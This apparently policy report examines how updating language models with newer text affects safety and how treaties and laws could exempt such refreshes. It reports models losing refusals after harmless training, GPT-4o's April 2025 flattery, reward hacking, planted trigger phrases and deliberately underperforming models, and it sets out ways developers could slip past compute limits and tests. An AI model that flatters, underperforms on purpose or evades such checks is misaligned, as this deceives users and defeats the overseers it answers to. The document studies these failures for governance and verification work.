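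How much training weakened refusals depended heavily on the data. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, weakened them in all 21 low-rank versions of seven of the models, and the share of harmful requests obeyed rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Training on mathematics or medical questions mostly had little effect. Updating all the weights weakened refusals more than low-rank training did. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed 0.7% of the harmful requests before training and between 53.5% and 84.4% after full-weight training on instruction data.

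Other experiments found more damage from mathematics. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), training on the GSM8K problems nearly quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests against models with ordinary pretraining, but barely changed it for models whose pretraining had included safety measures. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after GSM8K training, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost none in the same model. The length of training or the choice of safety test may explain the difference. Developers can't assume that an update is safe just because its subject is harmless.

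Cao and colleagues also investigated whether the models had forgotten which requests were harmful. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal vectors and applied it, unchanged, to the later versions. They measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests as

d′ = (mean score for harmful − mean score for harmless) / spread of the scores

and divided this by the original model's d′. A result of 1 means that the separation hasn't changed. At the last token of the request, the result was between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version, so the models still represented the difference. At the last token before the answer, it fell to a median of 0.38 in versions with weakened refusals, compared with 0.87 in the rest. There, the gap between the two means had shrunk to about half its size and the spread had grown by about 30%.

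So the models still encoded which requests were harmful, but that information had less influence on their answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless training disrupts the output-side mechanism that produces refusals. The change can begin quickly. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, the separation before the answer had fallen to a median of 0.50 after 25 training steps, or 200 examples.

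This evidence applies most directly to developers who continue training a finished assistant on conversations. A knowledge update normally uses raw text, and the tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that raw documents can do much less damage to safety. A developer who updates the base model and repeats post-training would also teach it to refuse again. But reusing the weight differences from earlier post-training, or adding a small set of new examples, would not necessarily restore refusals. A test of facts and skills would not detect their loss.

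### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "fresher data" among the changes in the update, along with better use of user feedback and of the model's memory of earlier conversations.

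OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have caused the flattery. The company believes they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. Memory sometimes made the problem worse. OpenAI does not explain how the newer data might have contributed, so this is weak evidence that facts alone caused the flattery.

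The case is better evidence that testing each change separately isn't enough. If S is a score for flattery, the part that appears only when a developer combines two changes A and B is

S(A and B) − S(A) − S(B) + S(neither)

If each change alone raised the score from 0 to 1, but both together raised it to 5, the interaction between them would account for 3 of the 5 points. An inspector who tested the newer text with the old post-training, and then the new post-training with the old text, would not see those 3 points, and could approve both changes but miss a problem with the finished model.

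OpenAI also failed to catch the flattery when it tested the combined model. The results of its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users seemed to like it. OpenAI had expected a fairly subtle update and did not announce it in advance.

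### Concentrated and diluted text

In most of these experiments, a much larger share of the training text dealt with the claim or topic than would in a refresh. The table compares these shares.

| Experiment | Amount of relevant text | Share of training text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, false claims | 20 million tokens | Half of documents | Belief in most claims |
| Hu and colleagues, "always" documents | 150 million tokens, three passes | All | Reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% |
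| Tice and colleagues, bad examples | 5.5 billion tokens | About 1% | Harmful choices rose from 45% to 51% |
| Tice and colleagues, good examples | 5.5 billion tokens | About 1% | Harmful choices fell from 45% to 9% |
| Tice and colleagues, ordinary text about AI | About 50 billion tokens | About 9% | Harmful choices were 45% with it and 31% without it |

The last row is the closest to realistic proportions, since it compares the web's usual amount of writing about AI with very little. The effect was large, but it came from a whole pretraining run, so it doesn't show how much one more year of such writing would change a model already trained on writing from earlier years.

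A refresh could still contain enough text to change a model's behaviour. Öncel and colleagues used 6 billion tokens in their smaller updates. If 9.3% of a refresh that size concerned AI, that would be about 560 million tokens, more than the 450 million that the reward-hacking models were trained on over three passes. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, 5 million tokens were usually enough to teach a model a single claim, and that would be less than 0.1% of the refresh.

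But real pages disagree with each other, and Slocum and colleagues found that consistency with the claim was one of the most important features of their documents. A year's writing about AI includes praise, alarm, advertisements and jokes, and much of it isn't about how a model ought to act. Hu and colleagues also warn that they made the claims artificially prominent by putting all the documents together at the end of pretraining. A large body of mixed opinion would probably change a model's behaviour less than the same amount of text repeating one claim.

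Another experiment suggests that the number of relevant examples may matter more than their share of the training text. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work by Souly and colleagues, who taught models to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. A few hundred examples were enough, and they worked as well on a model with 13 billion weights as on one with 600 million. However, a rare trigger phrase has almost no competing text, while a web crawl contains many conflicting accounts of how AI behaves. Dilution therefore probably protects better against a general change in conduct than against a narrow one that somebody planted on purpose.

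No published experiment appears to have measured refusals, flattery and cheating before and after an ordinary refresh on web text. The post-trained models from the refresh by Öncel and colleagues would suit such a test.

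## How draft treaties and laws treat model updates

Few of the rules that might apply to a refresh distinguish new facts from new skills. Under draft treaties and existing laws, the treatment of an update depends on how much computation it uses, whether an AI system helped to make it, or whether the developer described it in advance. The same refresh could therefore be legal under one rule and illegal under another, for reasons unrelated to what the model learned.

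### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans until developers can build it safely, which might take decades.

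The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's weights by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. It defines post-training as any training run after pretraining, and adds that all training of a model created before the agreement took effect counts as post-training. This definition is much broader than the usual one and would include continual pretraining on last month's news.

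Three levels of computation then determine what a developer may do:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a run needs no report or approval.
- Above 10²² FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, obtain approval and accept monitoring.
- Above 10²³ FLOP for post-training, or 10²⁴ for any training run, the draft prohibits the run.

The lower limit for post-training exists because many capable models are already public. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Nobody can recall released weights, but the coalition could stop people from making large changes to them.

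Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. In a separate post on the thresholds, MIRI adds that it may be too late to contain a dangerous model by the time anyone can test it, whereas a developer can estimate a training run's computation before it starts. MIRI also admits that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, so it set the limits well below the computation used for the leading models of 2025.

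This reasoning is stronger for a new model than for a refresh, which starts from a model that people can already test. Those tests give an inspector a baseline, but they don't make the outcome of the refresh predictable.

### Getting a refresh approved

A refresh using more than 10²² FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the training facility. Either could refuse or require changes. The developer would have to give the Coalition Technical Body, which would administer the agreement, all the training code, an estimate of the computation, and supervised access to all the training data. A company that updated its model every month would need this approval for each update, unless the body agreed to a simpler arrangement.

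Under Article II, the coalition would assume that any unauthorised AI development above the limits was aimed at creating superintelligence, whatever the developer's actual purpose. This would apply even to a training run that the developer described as a refresh.

The draft would let the body authorise exceptions, and gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, describes these as specialised runs. The body's Director-General could add other activities judged safe, subject to a veto by the United States or China. A factual update could qualify this way, but a general-purpose language model with newer knowledge has little in common with the listed examples.

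The wording of the exceptions also leaves a gap. They may allow runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or presume approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but the draft does not mention the separate post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP here. A refresh of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would fall in the range where the body could presume approval, but above the level at which Article IV bans post-training. The drafters probably meant an exception to override the ban, but they would need to say so.

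The draft would also restrict monitored runs to techniques on an approved list. MIRI says the list would probably include methods that predate the agreement and exclude later ones, which would be evidence of forbidden research. Ordinary continual pretraining and replay are old enough to qualify, but a new way of separating facts from skills might be too recent. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes data curation, so even a better filter for removing lessons from a web crawl could need to be on the list.

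Research on such methods might also be restricted. MIRI's summary describes limits on research that would greatly increase general capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to build systems with such capabilities. The coalition's research controllers would decide whether the 2.6-fold reduction in compute from rolling updates in *TiC-LM* counts as dramatic.

During a monitored run, the body could request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it found worrying capabilities or behaviour. This is the only step in the approval process that depends on how the update changes the model.

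### How much text the limits allow

Training computation is usually estimated at 6 FLOP per weight for each token. Two of these operations are multiplying an input by the weight and adding the result to a sum, and about four more go to working out how to adjust the weight. For a mixture-of-experts model, the estimate includes only the weights active for each token.

DeepSeek-V3 provides a check on the estimate. It has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues put the figure at 3 × 10²⁴.

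Updating Llama-3.1-8B on 6 billion tokens would take about 1/35 of the computation at which monitoring begins. The table extends the calculation to larger models. The model in the last row is the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which uses all its weights for every token.

| Active weights | FLOP for 6 billion tokens | Tokens before approval is needed | Tokens before the ban applies |
|---|---|---|---|
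| 8 billion | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 208 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| 37 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 45 billion | 450 billion |
| 405 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 4.1 billion | 41 billion |

So a developer could refresh a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 40 billion tokens, the larger amount that Öncel and colleagues used, without approval. For models of this size, the draft already has a kind of exemption, based on the size of the update instead of its content. A model with ten times as many active weights could still be refreshed, but even a modest refresh would need approval.

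The same allowance would cover the *s1* reasoning run, which used at most 1/400 of the monitored level. MIRI accepts some risk of this kind because its main aim is to prevent superintelligence, not every improvement on current models. Freezing skills at their present level would require a different rule.

Small updates would be hard to police anyway. The draft would require only clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips to be housed in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum speed with low-precision arithmetic, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. At that speed, the 8-billion-weight refresh would take about five hours, so a university laboratory could do it overnight on unmonitored equipment.

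In a monitored facility, the operator would have to show that its chips were not doing prohibited training. According to MIRI's summary, the technical body could also restrict features such as the bandwidth between chips, to prevent workloads typical of large training runs. A facility with these limits might still answer users' questions well but be slow to update a large model, even when the update was legal.

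Measuring computation also misses some ways of changing a model. Adding a weight difference from earlier post-training, as in *Chat Vector*, involves no optimisation, so it might not count as a training run. Direct editing with ROME probably would count, since it optimises a new output vector, but it uses far too little computation to matter under the draft.

The limits may tighten over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and says newer data suggest a faster trend. If progress continued despite the research restrictions, and the coalition cut the monitored level to a third each year to compensate, the 37-billion-weight model's allowance would fall from 45 billion tokens to 15 billion after one year and 5 billion after two. The same advances might let a model learn more from each token, but a refresh would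 still have to include the new text and enough old text to prevent forgetting.

A developer who could no longer refresh an old model might consider replacing it. Under the draft, the developer could get approval to train an 8-billion-weight model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, because that takes 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the limit for a new model is 10²⁴. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would take more than three times the limit. Modest updates would be the only legal way to change the weights of the most capable existing models.

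### One update or a series of updates

When a developer updates a model repeatedly, it matters whether the limits apply to each update or to the total. Suppose a developer trains a 37-billion-weight model on 40 billion tokens every month. Each update takes 8.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, just below the monitored level. Twelve updates take 1.07 × 10²³ FLOP, above the level at which the draft prohibits post-training.

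The operative wording favours counting each update separately. Articles II and IV set limits for a "training run" and contain no rule for adding runs together. On this reading, the developer in the example could update the model every month indefinitely without submitting a report.

In the same document's commentary, however, Scher and colleagues write that Article IV sets thresholds by "the total operations used to train an AI", which suggests the opposite. If this total covered every later update, the twelfth update in the example would be illegal. The total presumably could not include the original pretraining of existing models, since many of those models used more than 10²⁴ FLOP and the draft plainly allows some further training of them.

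A regulator might also argue that a planned series of updates is one training run. The definition of a training run includes large-scale searches over training settings and "iterative self-play or curriculum training", which can each consist of many separate stages. A monthly schedule that reuses the same code and weights looks fairly similar. But a developer could answer that the text for next month's update does not exist yet, so that update can hardly be a stage of a process that has already begun.

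Article V of the draft forbids owners from splitting up clusters of chips, or rotating chips among sites, to avoid monitoring. Surprisingly, Article IV has no similar ban on dividing a large training run into small ones. A developer might even train several updates in parallel, each below the limit, and merge the resulting weights.

Counting all updates toward one lifetime limit would close this loophole, but it would also eventually block updates meant only to refresh knowledge. In the example, the model would reach that limit in less than a year. A limit that reset each year would let refreshes continue, but someone would have to choose the yearly amount, and a developer could still use it to add skills.

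### ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs

ControlAI's approach depends instead on who or what improves the model. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) sets out conditions for avoiding human extinction from AI and policies to enforce them. Its first phase is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. One condition of this phase is that AI systems must not improve other AI systems, because a model that could do so might quickly outgrow every other safeguard.

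Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained on the Future of Life Institute Podcast (*Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*) how the group tried to keep this ban narrow. The ban covers "found systems" that improve other found systems. The plan uses this term for programs that developers produce through mathematical optimisation, as they do when they train a language model, instead of writing the instructions themselves. People could still improve AI, and handwritten programs could still optimise other handwritten programs.

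Miotti said that the policy forbids GPT-4 from considerably helping to develop GPT-5. It allows an AI system to transcribe a meeting of AI developers, and it does not cover the use of AI to design chips. When the interviewer described an OpenAI researcher who uses a language model to write code for improving OpenAI's systems, Miotti called it an interesting case and said that courts would have to settle borderline cases.

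Critics thought the condition was too broad. One argued that it would either be too unpopular to become law or have to be so weak that it achieved little, and that it addressed few dangers that the plan's other conditions missed. The plan's authors replied that the definition of found systems excluded most software, which greatly reduced the condition's burden. The critics answered that nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, is a found system.

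The definition protects ordinary software, which few people would have wanted to ban. But it doesn't separate harmless changes to a language model from dangerous ones, because the old model, the new model and most of the tools used to turn one into the other are all found systems.

For a refresh, the ban would therefore depend on the tools. Engineers who collected a year of news, cleaned it with handwritten rules and trained a model on it would comply, even if the text happened to teach the model new skills. Most current methods involve more help from AI:

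- The pages in FineWeb-Edu, which Öncel and colleagues used, came through a filter trained on a Llama model's ratings of educational value.
- In Active Reading, a model writes the study material from which it then learns facts.
- Post-training often relies on examples or grades from another model.
- An AI system may have written part of the training code.

A court would have to decide which of these counts as improving a model. The filter looks minor, though it probably helped to raise some school science scores. Active Reading mainly improved factual recall. If recall counts as an improvement, the ban would cover one of the best methods for adding facts. If it doesn't, courts would have to distinguish facts from skills, which the policy does not do.

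AI-written web pages are now so common that, under a strict reading of the ban, training on nearly any unfiltered web crawl could violate it, even though nobody generated those pages to improve a model. A sensible reading would probably cover only cases where somebody uses an AI system in order to develop another.

In 2024, a group of scientists proposed a red line against AI systems improving themselves without human approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses this red line and recommends, among other things, that developers detect AI agents that start unauthorised training runs. A knowledge update that people planned and approved would not cross the red line, however much AI they used to prepare it.

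### Licences for modified models

ControlAI's proposals for US law came closer to a refresh exemption. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) recommends a regulator that would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a hundred times MIRI's limit for post-training. Data centres and cloud companies would need a licence above a certain computing speed.

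The third licence covers applications built on a licensed model. It is also meant to keep modified models within the safety rules, particularly when their capabilities increase. New submissions would receive automatic approval if they were substantially similar to existing licences "with no significant capability upgrades". A factual update fits that description well. The developer would not have to claim that the update added only facts, because a gain in skill would be acceptable if it was not significant.

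ControlAI leaves "significant" undefined and makes an expert board responsible for defining the thresholds and capabilities that matter for licensing. Those definitions would largely determine how an update is treated. For example, a regulator who looked only at average scores would automatically approve a refresh like OLMo2-7B's, while one who looked at individual tests might not.

Automatic approval would not lift the other prohibitions. In the same document, ControlAI repeats the ban on AIs improving AIs and wants the regulator to enforce such prohibitions even on models below the licensing thresholds. A refresh could therefore qualify as a minor modification and still be illegal because of how the developer made it. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, which lists policies for individual countries, names "automated AI research" as a precursor of superintelligence to prohibit.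 That wording would restrict a refresh less, since filtering web pages with a classifier is not obviously research.

### Modified models in existing law

Existing laws mostly allow updates but specify when an update creates new duties, such as testing and disclosure. Their boundaries can therefore be less precise than a ban's. The European Union, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and California have each had to define when a change to a model or system creates such duties.

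The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of general-purpose models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explains when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The main test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

This threshold is very high for a refresh. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so another developer would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to reach the one-third threshold. The refresh by Öncel and colleagues used 6 billion. For DeepSeek-V3, the threshold would be about 4.9 trillion tokens, roughly eleven times the amount at which MIRI's draft would ban the update.

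If the modifier doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. The lower limit would allow training on about 150 billion tokens for a model with 37 billion active weights, which is still ample for a yearly refresh.

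By contrast, when a company updates its own model after the main pretraining run, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. But the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the cumulative computation used for its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, so computation used for refreshes counts toward the total. MIRI's Article IV has no such cumulative rule. The threshold is so high that the rule would rarely matter for refreshes. If DeepSeek-V3 were trained on 40 billion more tokens each month, it would take about sixty years to reach the threshold.

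According to an explanatory recital in the Act, the total covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, including the generation of synthetic data. MIRI's definition of a training run seems to leave out the computation used to generate such data. A developer could also use the recital to argue that a purely factual update doesn't count, because its purpose is not to enhance capabilities. This argument is not strong, though, because a model that can answer more questions is more capable in the everyday sense.

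The Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical care, to be assessed before they go on sale and again after any substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes do not count as substantial modifications when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. This provision applies to finished systems with a stated purpose and does not exempt updates to general-purpose models.

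The FDA has a more developed version of the same idea for medical devices. Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. A manufacturer submits a plan along with the device, in three parts:

1. A description of the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, including the data, the retraining method and the results that an update must achieve.
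3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the plan for a program that looks for fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that the program finds at least as many fractures as before and raises no more false alarms. The plan would not cover an update that failed either test.

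The FDA aims to keep devices safe and effective, so a plan can allow a device to improve. A refresh exemption under a ban on capability gains would need an upper limit on performance as well as a lower one. The fracture program also performs a single task, which two or three measurements can describe fairly well. A language model has thousands of uses, and nobody could list the acceptable result for each.

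California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Like the EU, California counts the compute used for the original training run plus any the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Developers of these models must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

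The law does not define that phrase. Large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A company could therefore state that it treats knowledge refreshes as minor unless certain test scores change by a set amount. This is reasonable for a disclosure law, because the public can see when a company has set a poor threshold. Under a ban, the same arrangement would let developers decide which of their own updates were legal.

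### Proposals to pace AI research

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to slow the most dangerous kinds of progress instead of stopping all large training runs. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes 23 policy ideas from the think tank IFP for dealing with the automation of AI research. IFP explains that capabilities might still improve much faster than today under this approach. If automated research passed a threshold, governments would encourage companies to move resources into safety research or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

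IFP describes spreading those benefits as putting computing power and staff into running models and developing new applications. A refresh is training, so it doesn't fit neatly into either activity, but it serves much the same end because a model that knows this year's tax rules is more useful. IFP also wants policies to slow the spread of existing capabilities as little as possible, which is a good reason to allow routine updates. A refresh that AI agents planned and carried out themselves would be a harder case, because it would be both maintenance and automated AI development.

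Lawfare describes another proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a way of delaying superintelligence. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

A limit on pace could allow small gains in skill that a complete ban could not, so a developer would not need to prove that a refresh added only facts. The gains would still have to be added up, because if each monthly refresh raised a model's average score by half a point, every refresh would stay within the one-point margin that Öncel and colleagues used, but the score would rise 6 points in a year.

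## Ways to write and check a refresh-only exemption

An exemption for refreshes has to depend on something an inspector can check. A rule could specify which text a developer may use, which methods, or how much computation. It could limit how much test scores may change, or require approval of a plan before training starts. It could also forbid all changes to the weights and have developers supply new facts through retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and puts them in the prompt.

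| Basis of the exemption | What an inspector needs | Skill gains it would allow | Harmless refreshes it would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | All the training text, with dates, and proof that the developer used nothing else | Anything the permitted pages teach | Those that need older text or worked examples |
| Method | Both sets of weights and the training code | Any skill that the permitted method can store | Those that use a newer or broader method |
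| Computation | Records of chip use | Short runs on well-chosen examples | Large refreshes of large models |
| Measured results | Both versions of the model and a large set of private questions | Gains inside the margin or outside the tests | Those whose scores move by chance or because of new facts |
| Approved plan | The plan, then the text, code and results | Gains that nobody foresaw | Urgent ones, and those that depart from the plan |
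| Fixed weights | Proof that the weights have not changed | Gains from better documents, prompts or tools | All of them |

The imaginary library release, with its renamed function, extra input and new order of calls, is a useful test of these rules.

### Limits on text, method and computation

If a rule on training text excluded tutorials, the refreshed model could learn the new name but still call the functions in the old order. Allowing tutorials would also let in whatever else they teach about programming.

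The amount of text also makes such a rule hard to enforce. Suppose a developer hides 1,000 reasoning examples, the number used in the *s1* experiment, among 6 million web pages. An inspector who read 1,000 pages at random would have a 15% chance of finding at least one example, and would need to read about 18,000 for a 95% chance. Software could search every page, but someone would have to define what counts as a lesson, and many ordinary pages would fit the definition.

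The inspector would also need proof that the developer used only the declared text. The inspector could get it by repeating the training and comparing the resulting weights, allowing for rounding differences. This takes as much compute as the refresh did, unless the inspector repeats only a few randomly chosen stretches between saved copies of the model.

A rule on method might permit only direct edits, or only changes to a separate store of facts. An edit could replace the function's old name with the new one. The new order of calls would be harder to edit in, because it applies to many different programs, and editing methods already do poorly on questions that follow indirectly from a single fact. A separate store might hold the whole pattern, but it could also hold any other useful code. Continual pretraining could teach all three changes, but a rule that permitted it without restricting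 the text would also permit training on mathematics textbooks.

A limit on computation would hardly restrict the library update. The library's documentation and tutorials might come to a million tokens. Training a model with 8 billion weights on them takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly 1/200,000 of the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. The developer could therefore train the model thoroughly on the new release, or on any other material of the same length.

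### What an equivalence test requires

Under a rule based on results, the exemption would depend on whether the update changed the model's abilities, regardless of how the developer made it. An ordinary significance test would not be an adequate check, because a developer could pass it by testing the model on too few questions to detect a change.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. It starts by assuming that the change Δ is at least as large as a margin m, and the data have to rule that out. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* writes the two hypotheses in this form:

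H₀: Δ ≤ −m or Δ ≥ m

H₁: −m < Δ < m

*Equivalence Tests* explains the usual procedure, which uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the result is surprisingly high for a model that really lost m points, and the other checks whether it is surprisingly low for a model that really gained m points. The model must pass both. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the change to lie entirely inside the margin.

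The number of questions depends on how many answers flip. Ask both versions the same questions, and score each question +1 if the answer goes from wrong to right, −1 if it goes from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. When there is no overall change, the variance of this score equals the share of answers that flip, p. The required number of questions is then

n = p(z₁ + z₂)² / m²

Suppose 10% of answers flip each way, so p is 0.20, and the margin is one percentage point, or 0.01. A 5% error rate on each side makes z₁ 1.645. For an 80% chance of passing when ability hasn't changed, each of the two tests can fail at most 10% of the time, which makes z₂ 1.282. So

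n = 0.20 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.01² ≈ 17,100

With that many questions, the model passes only if the measured change is smaller than about 0.44 points. The gap between 0.44 and 1 allows for chance. If the inspector gave the two versions different questions, and each version got half of them right, the same test would need about 43,000 questions per version.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84 for z₂, which would lower the number to about 12,400. But that gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of success, and the chance of passing both is only about 60%. The smaller number would be right for a rule that covered only gains, because the developer would then need to pass just one test. A ban on stronger models might reasonably take that form, although it would let a developer submit a damaged model and restore its skills later.

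It is uncertain how many answers would flip in a real refresh. On the news questions that Öncel and colleagues used, the total share of answers that flipped ranged from 3.3% for Llama-3.2-1B on multiple-choice questions from before its cutoff to 38.4% for OLMo2-7B on true/false questions from after its cutoff. A test would need about 2,800 questions at the lower rate and 33,000 at the higher rate. Flips could be rarer or more common on tests of skill.

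Some flips are also due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) used ten answers per question to compare successive versions of Llama and Qwen. It found no reliable change on 78.7% of questions for Llama and 72.0% for Qwen. Among the questions with a detectable change, many had large gains or large losses, which mostly cancelled out and left a small net gain. An inspector could reduce the noise in a test by collecting several answers to each question. The number of separate questions matters too. Related questions, such as several about one passage, provide less information than the same number of independent ones, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes corrections for this.

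The requirement is practical for short multiple-choice questions but much less so for the skills most relevant to a ban. With GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions and the same flip rate, a test could only establish that a model's score moved by less than about 9 points. With 100 long programming tasks, the smallest workable margin would be about 13 points. Writing thousands more such tasks would be expensive, and running both versions of the model on them would take a lot of computation.

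Testing each skill separately would stop a loss in one from hiding a gain in another, but a harmless refresh would be less likely to pass. If ten independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing an unchanged model, the chance that it passes all ten is 11%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 31,000 questions per test.

Singh's study of compressed models is a good guide to what happens when nobody requires a proper test. Developers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely to save memory, and they often say that performance is practically unchanged. None of 16 such claims came with a numerical margin set in advance. In 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the median share of answers that flipped was 12%, while the median change in score was 2.2 points. The two versions had exactly the same score in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of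 those they got different questions right.

The rules for marking answers also have to stay fixed. In a small experiment with one model, Singh marked the same text again, changing only the program that picks out the final answer. The score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Small gains over many updates

If a test compares each version only with the one before, monthly gains of 0.9 points stay within a one-point margin but add up to 10.8 points in a year.

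The kind of test affects how easily this could happen. If the rule is only that the measured score must move by less than one point, a model with a true gain of 0.9 points would pass about 61% of the time on 17,100 questions. It would pass the equivalence test only about 9% of the time, because the measured change would have to be below 0.44 points. But a model with a true gain of 0.4 points would pass the equivalence test about half the time, and twelve such gains add up to 4.8 points.

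The remedy is to compare every version with a fixed original, such as the model when the ban began. The developer with monthly gains of 0.9 points would then exceed the limit at the second update, with a total gain of 1.8. The inspector would have to keep the original weights and run them on each new set of questions, because scores on different questions aren't comparable. New questions are needed because old ones can leak onto the web and end up in the next refresh, and a model that has read the answers will score higher without being more able.

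Comparing updates with a fixed original requires more test questions as the model changes, because more of its answers will differ from the original's. If 20% of answers flipped each way instead of 10%, the test would need about 34,300 questions. Small, unplanned gains would also use up the lifetime margin. The 113 updates in *TiC-LM* raised the average score on general tasks by as much as 1.6 points, so a one-point margin would eventually have blocked further updates.

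A wider lifetime margin, say three points, would allow for such drift and need only a ninth as many questions as a one-point margin. But a developer could use all three points at once on a skill of their choice.

### Separating recall from skill

Tests of skill often depend on recent facts. Suppose 3% of the inspector's programming problems use the new library release, and the refresh raises the model's score on those problems from 20% to 70%. The overall score then rises by 1.5 points, which exceeds a one-point limit on improvement even if the model's score on the other problems doesn't change.

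Using only old questions would avoid this, but old questions are the most likely to have leaked into the training text, and they can't show whether a refresh worked. A better design gives the relevant documents to both versions of the model. Dai and colleagues asked their news questions in three ways: without help, with articles that a search program found, and with the article that contained the answer. The third method tests reading, since a model doesn't need to remember the event to answer correctly.

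An inspector could do the same with the library's documentation. These scores are invented:

| Version | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 60% |
| Refreshed | 50% | 62% |

The refreshed model leads by 30 points without the documentation but by only 2 points with it. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing the new release, and the remaining 2 points might be a gain in programming skill. The problems need to be hard enough that neither version gets nearly everything right with the documentation, or a difference in skill would not show.

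Those 2 points could still have another cause. A model trained on text about the new release may also be better at using its documentation. Dai and colleagues found a similar pattern with news, where most models did worse on more recent events even with the right article in the prompt.

Invented material removes this advantage. The inspector could make up a small library, with functions and documentation, much as *CodeUpdateArena* invents changes to real ones, then ask both versions to write programs with it. Neither version has seen the library, so a difference in their scores would have to come from how well they read, reason and program. The inspector would need new material for each round, because anything published could end up in the next web crawl.

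The same approach works for other skills, such as applying an invented tax rule to a set of accounts or deducing consequences from an invented scientific law. It is less useful for skills that depend heavily on background knowledge. For example, a model that has improved at diagnosing real diseases might show little improvement on invented ones.

Together, these tests would handle the library example fairly well. The model's score on problems that use the new release could rise by any amount, but its scores on the invented library and on older problems would have to stay within the margin.

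### Comparing two versions from the inside

Tests can only find changes in the abilities they cover, and they can miss a skill that a developer has trained the model to hide. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier exercise in which auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The auditors classified only one correctly.

Another approach, called model diffing, is to look for differences between the two versions without deciding in advance what to test, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) emphasises as an advantage. Model diffing has developed quickly since 2025, and researchers can now compare the models' internal vectors, outputs or weights.

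Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared internal vectors. They ran the original and the further-trained model on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and recorded the vectors at the middle layer for the first five tokens. They then averaged the difference:

δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

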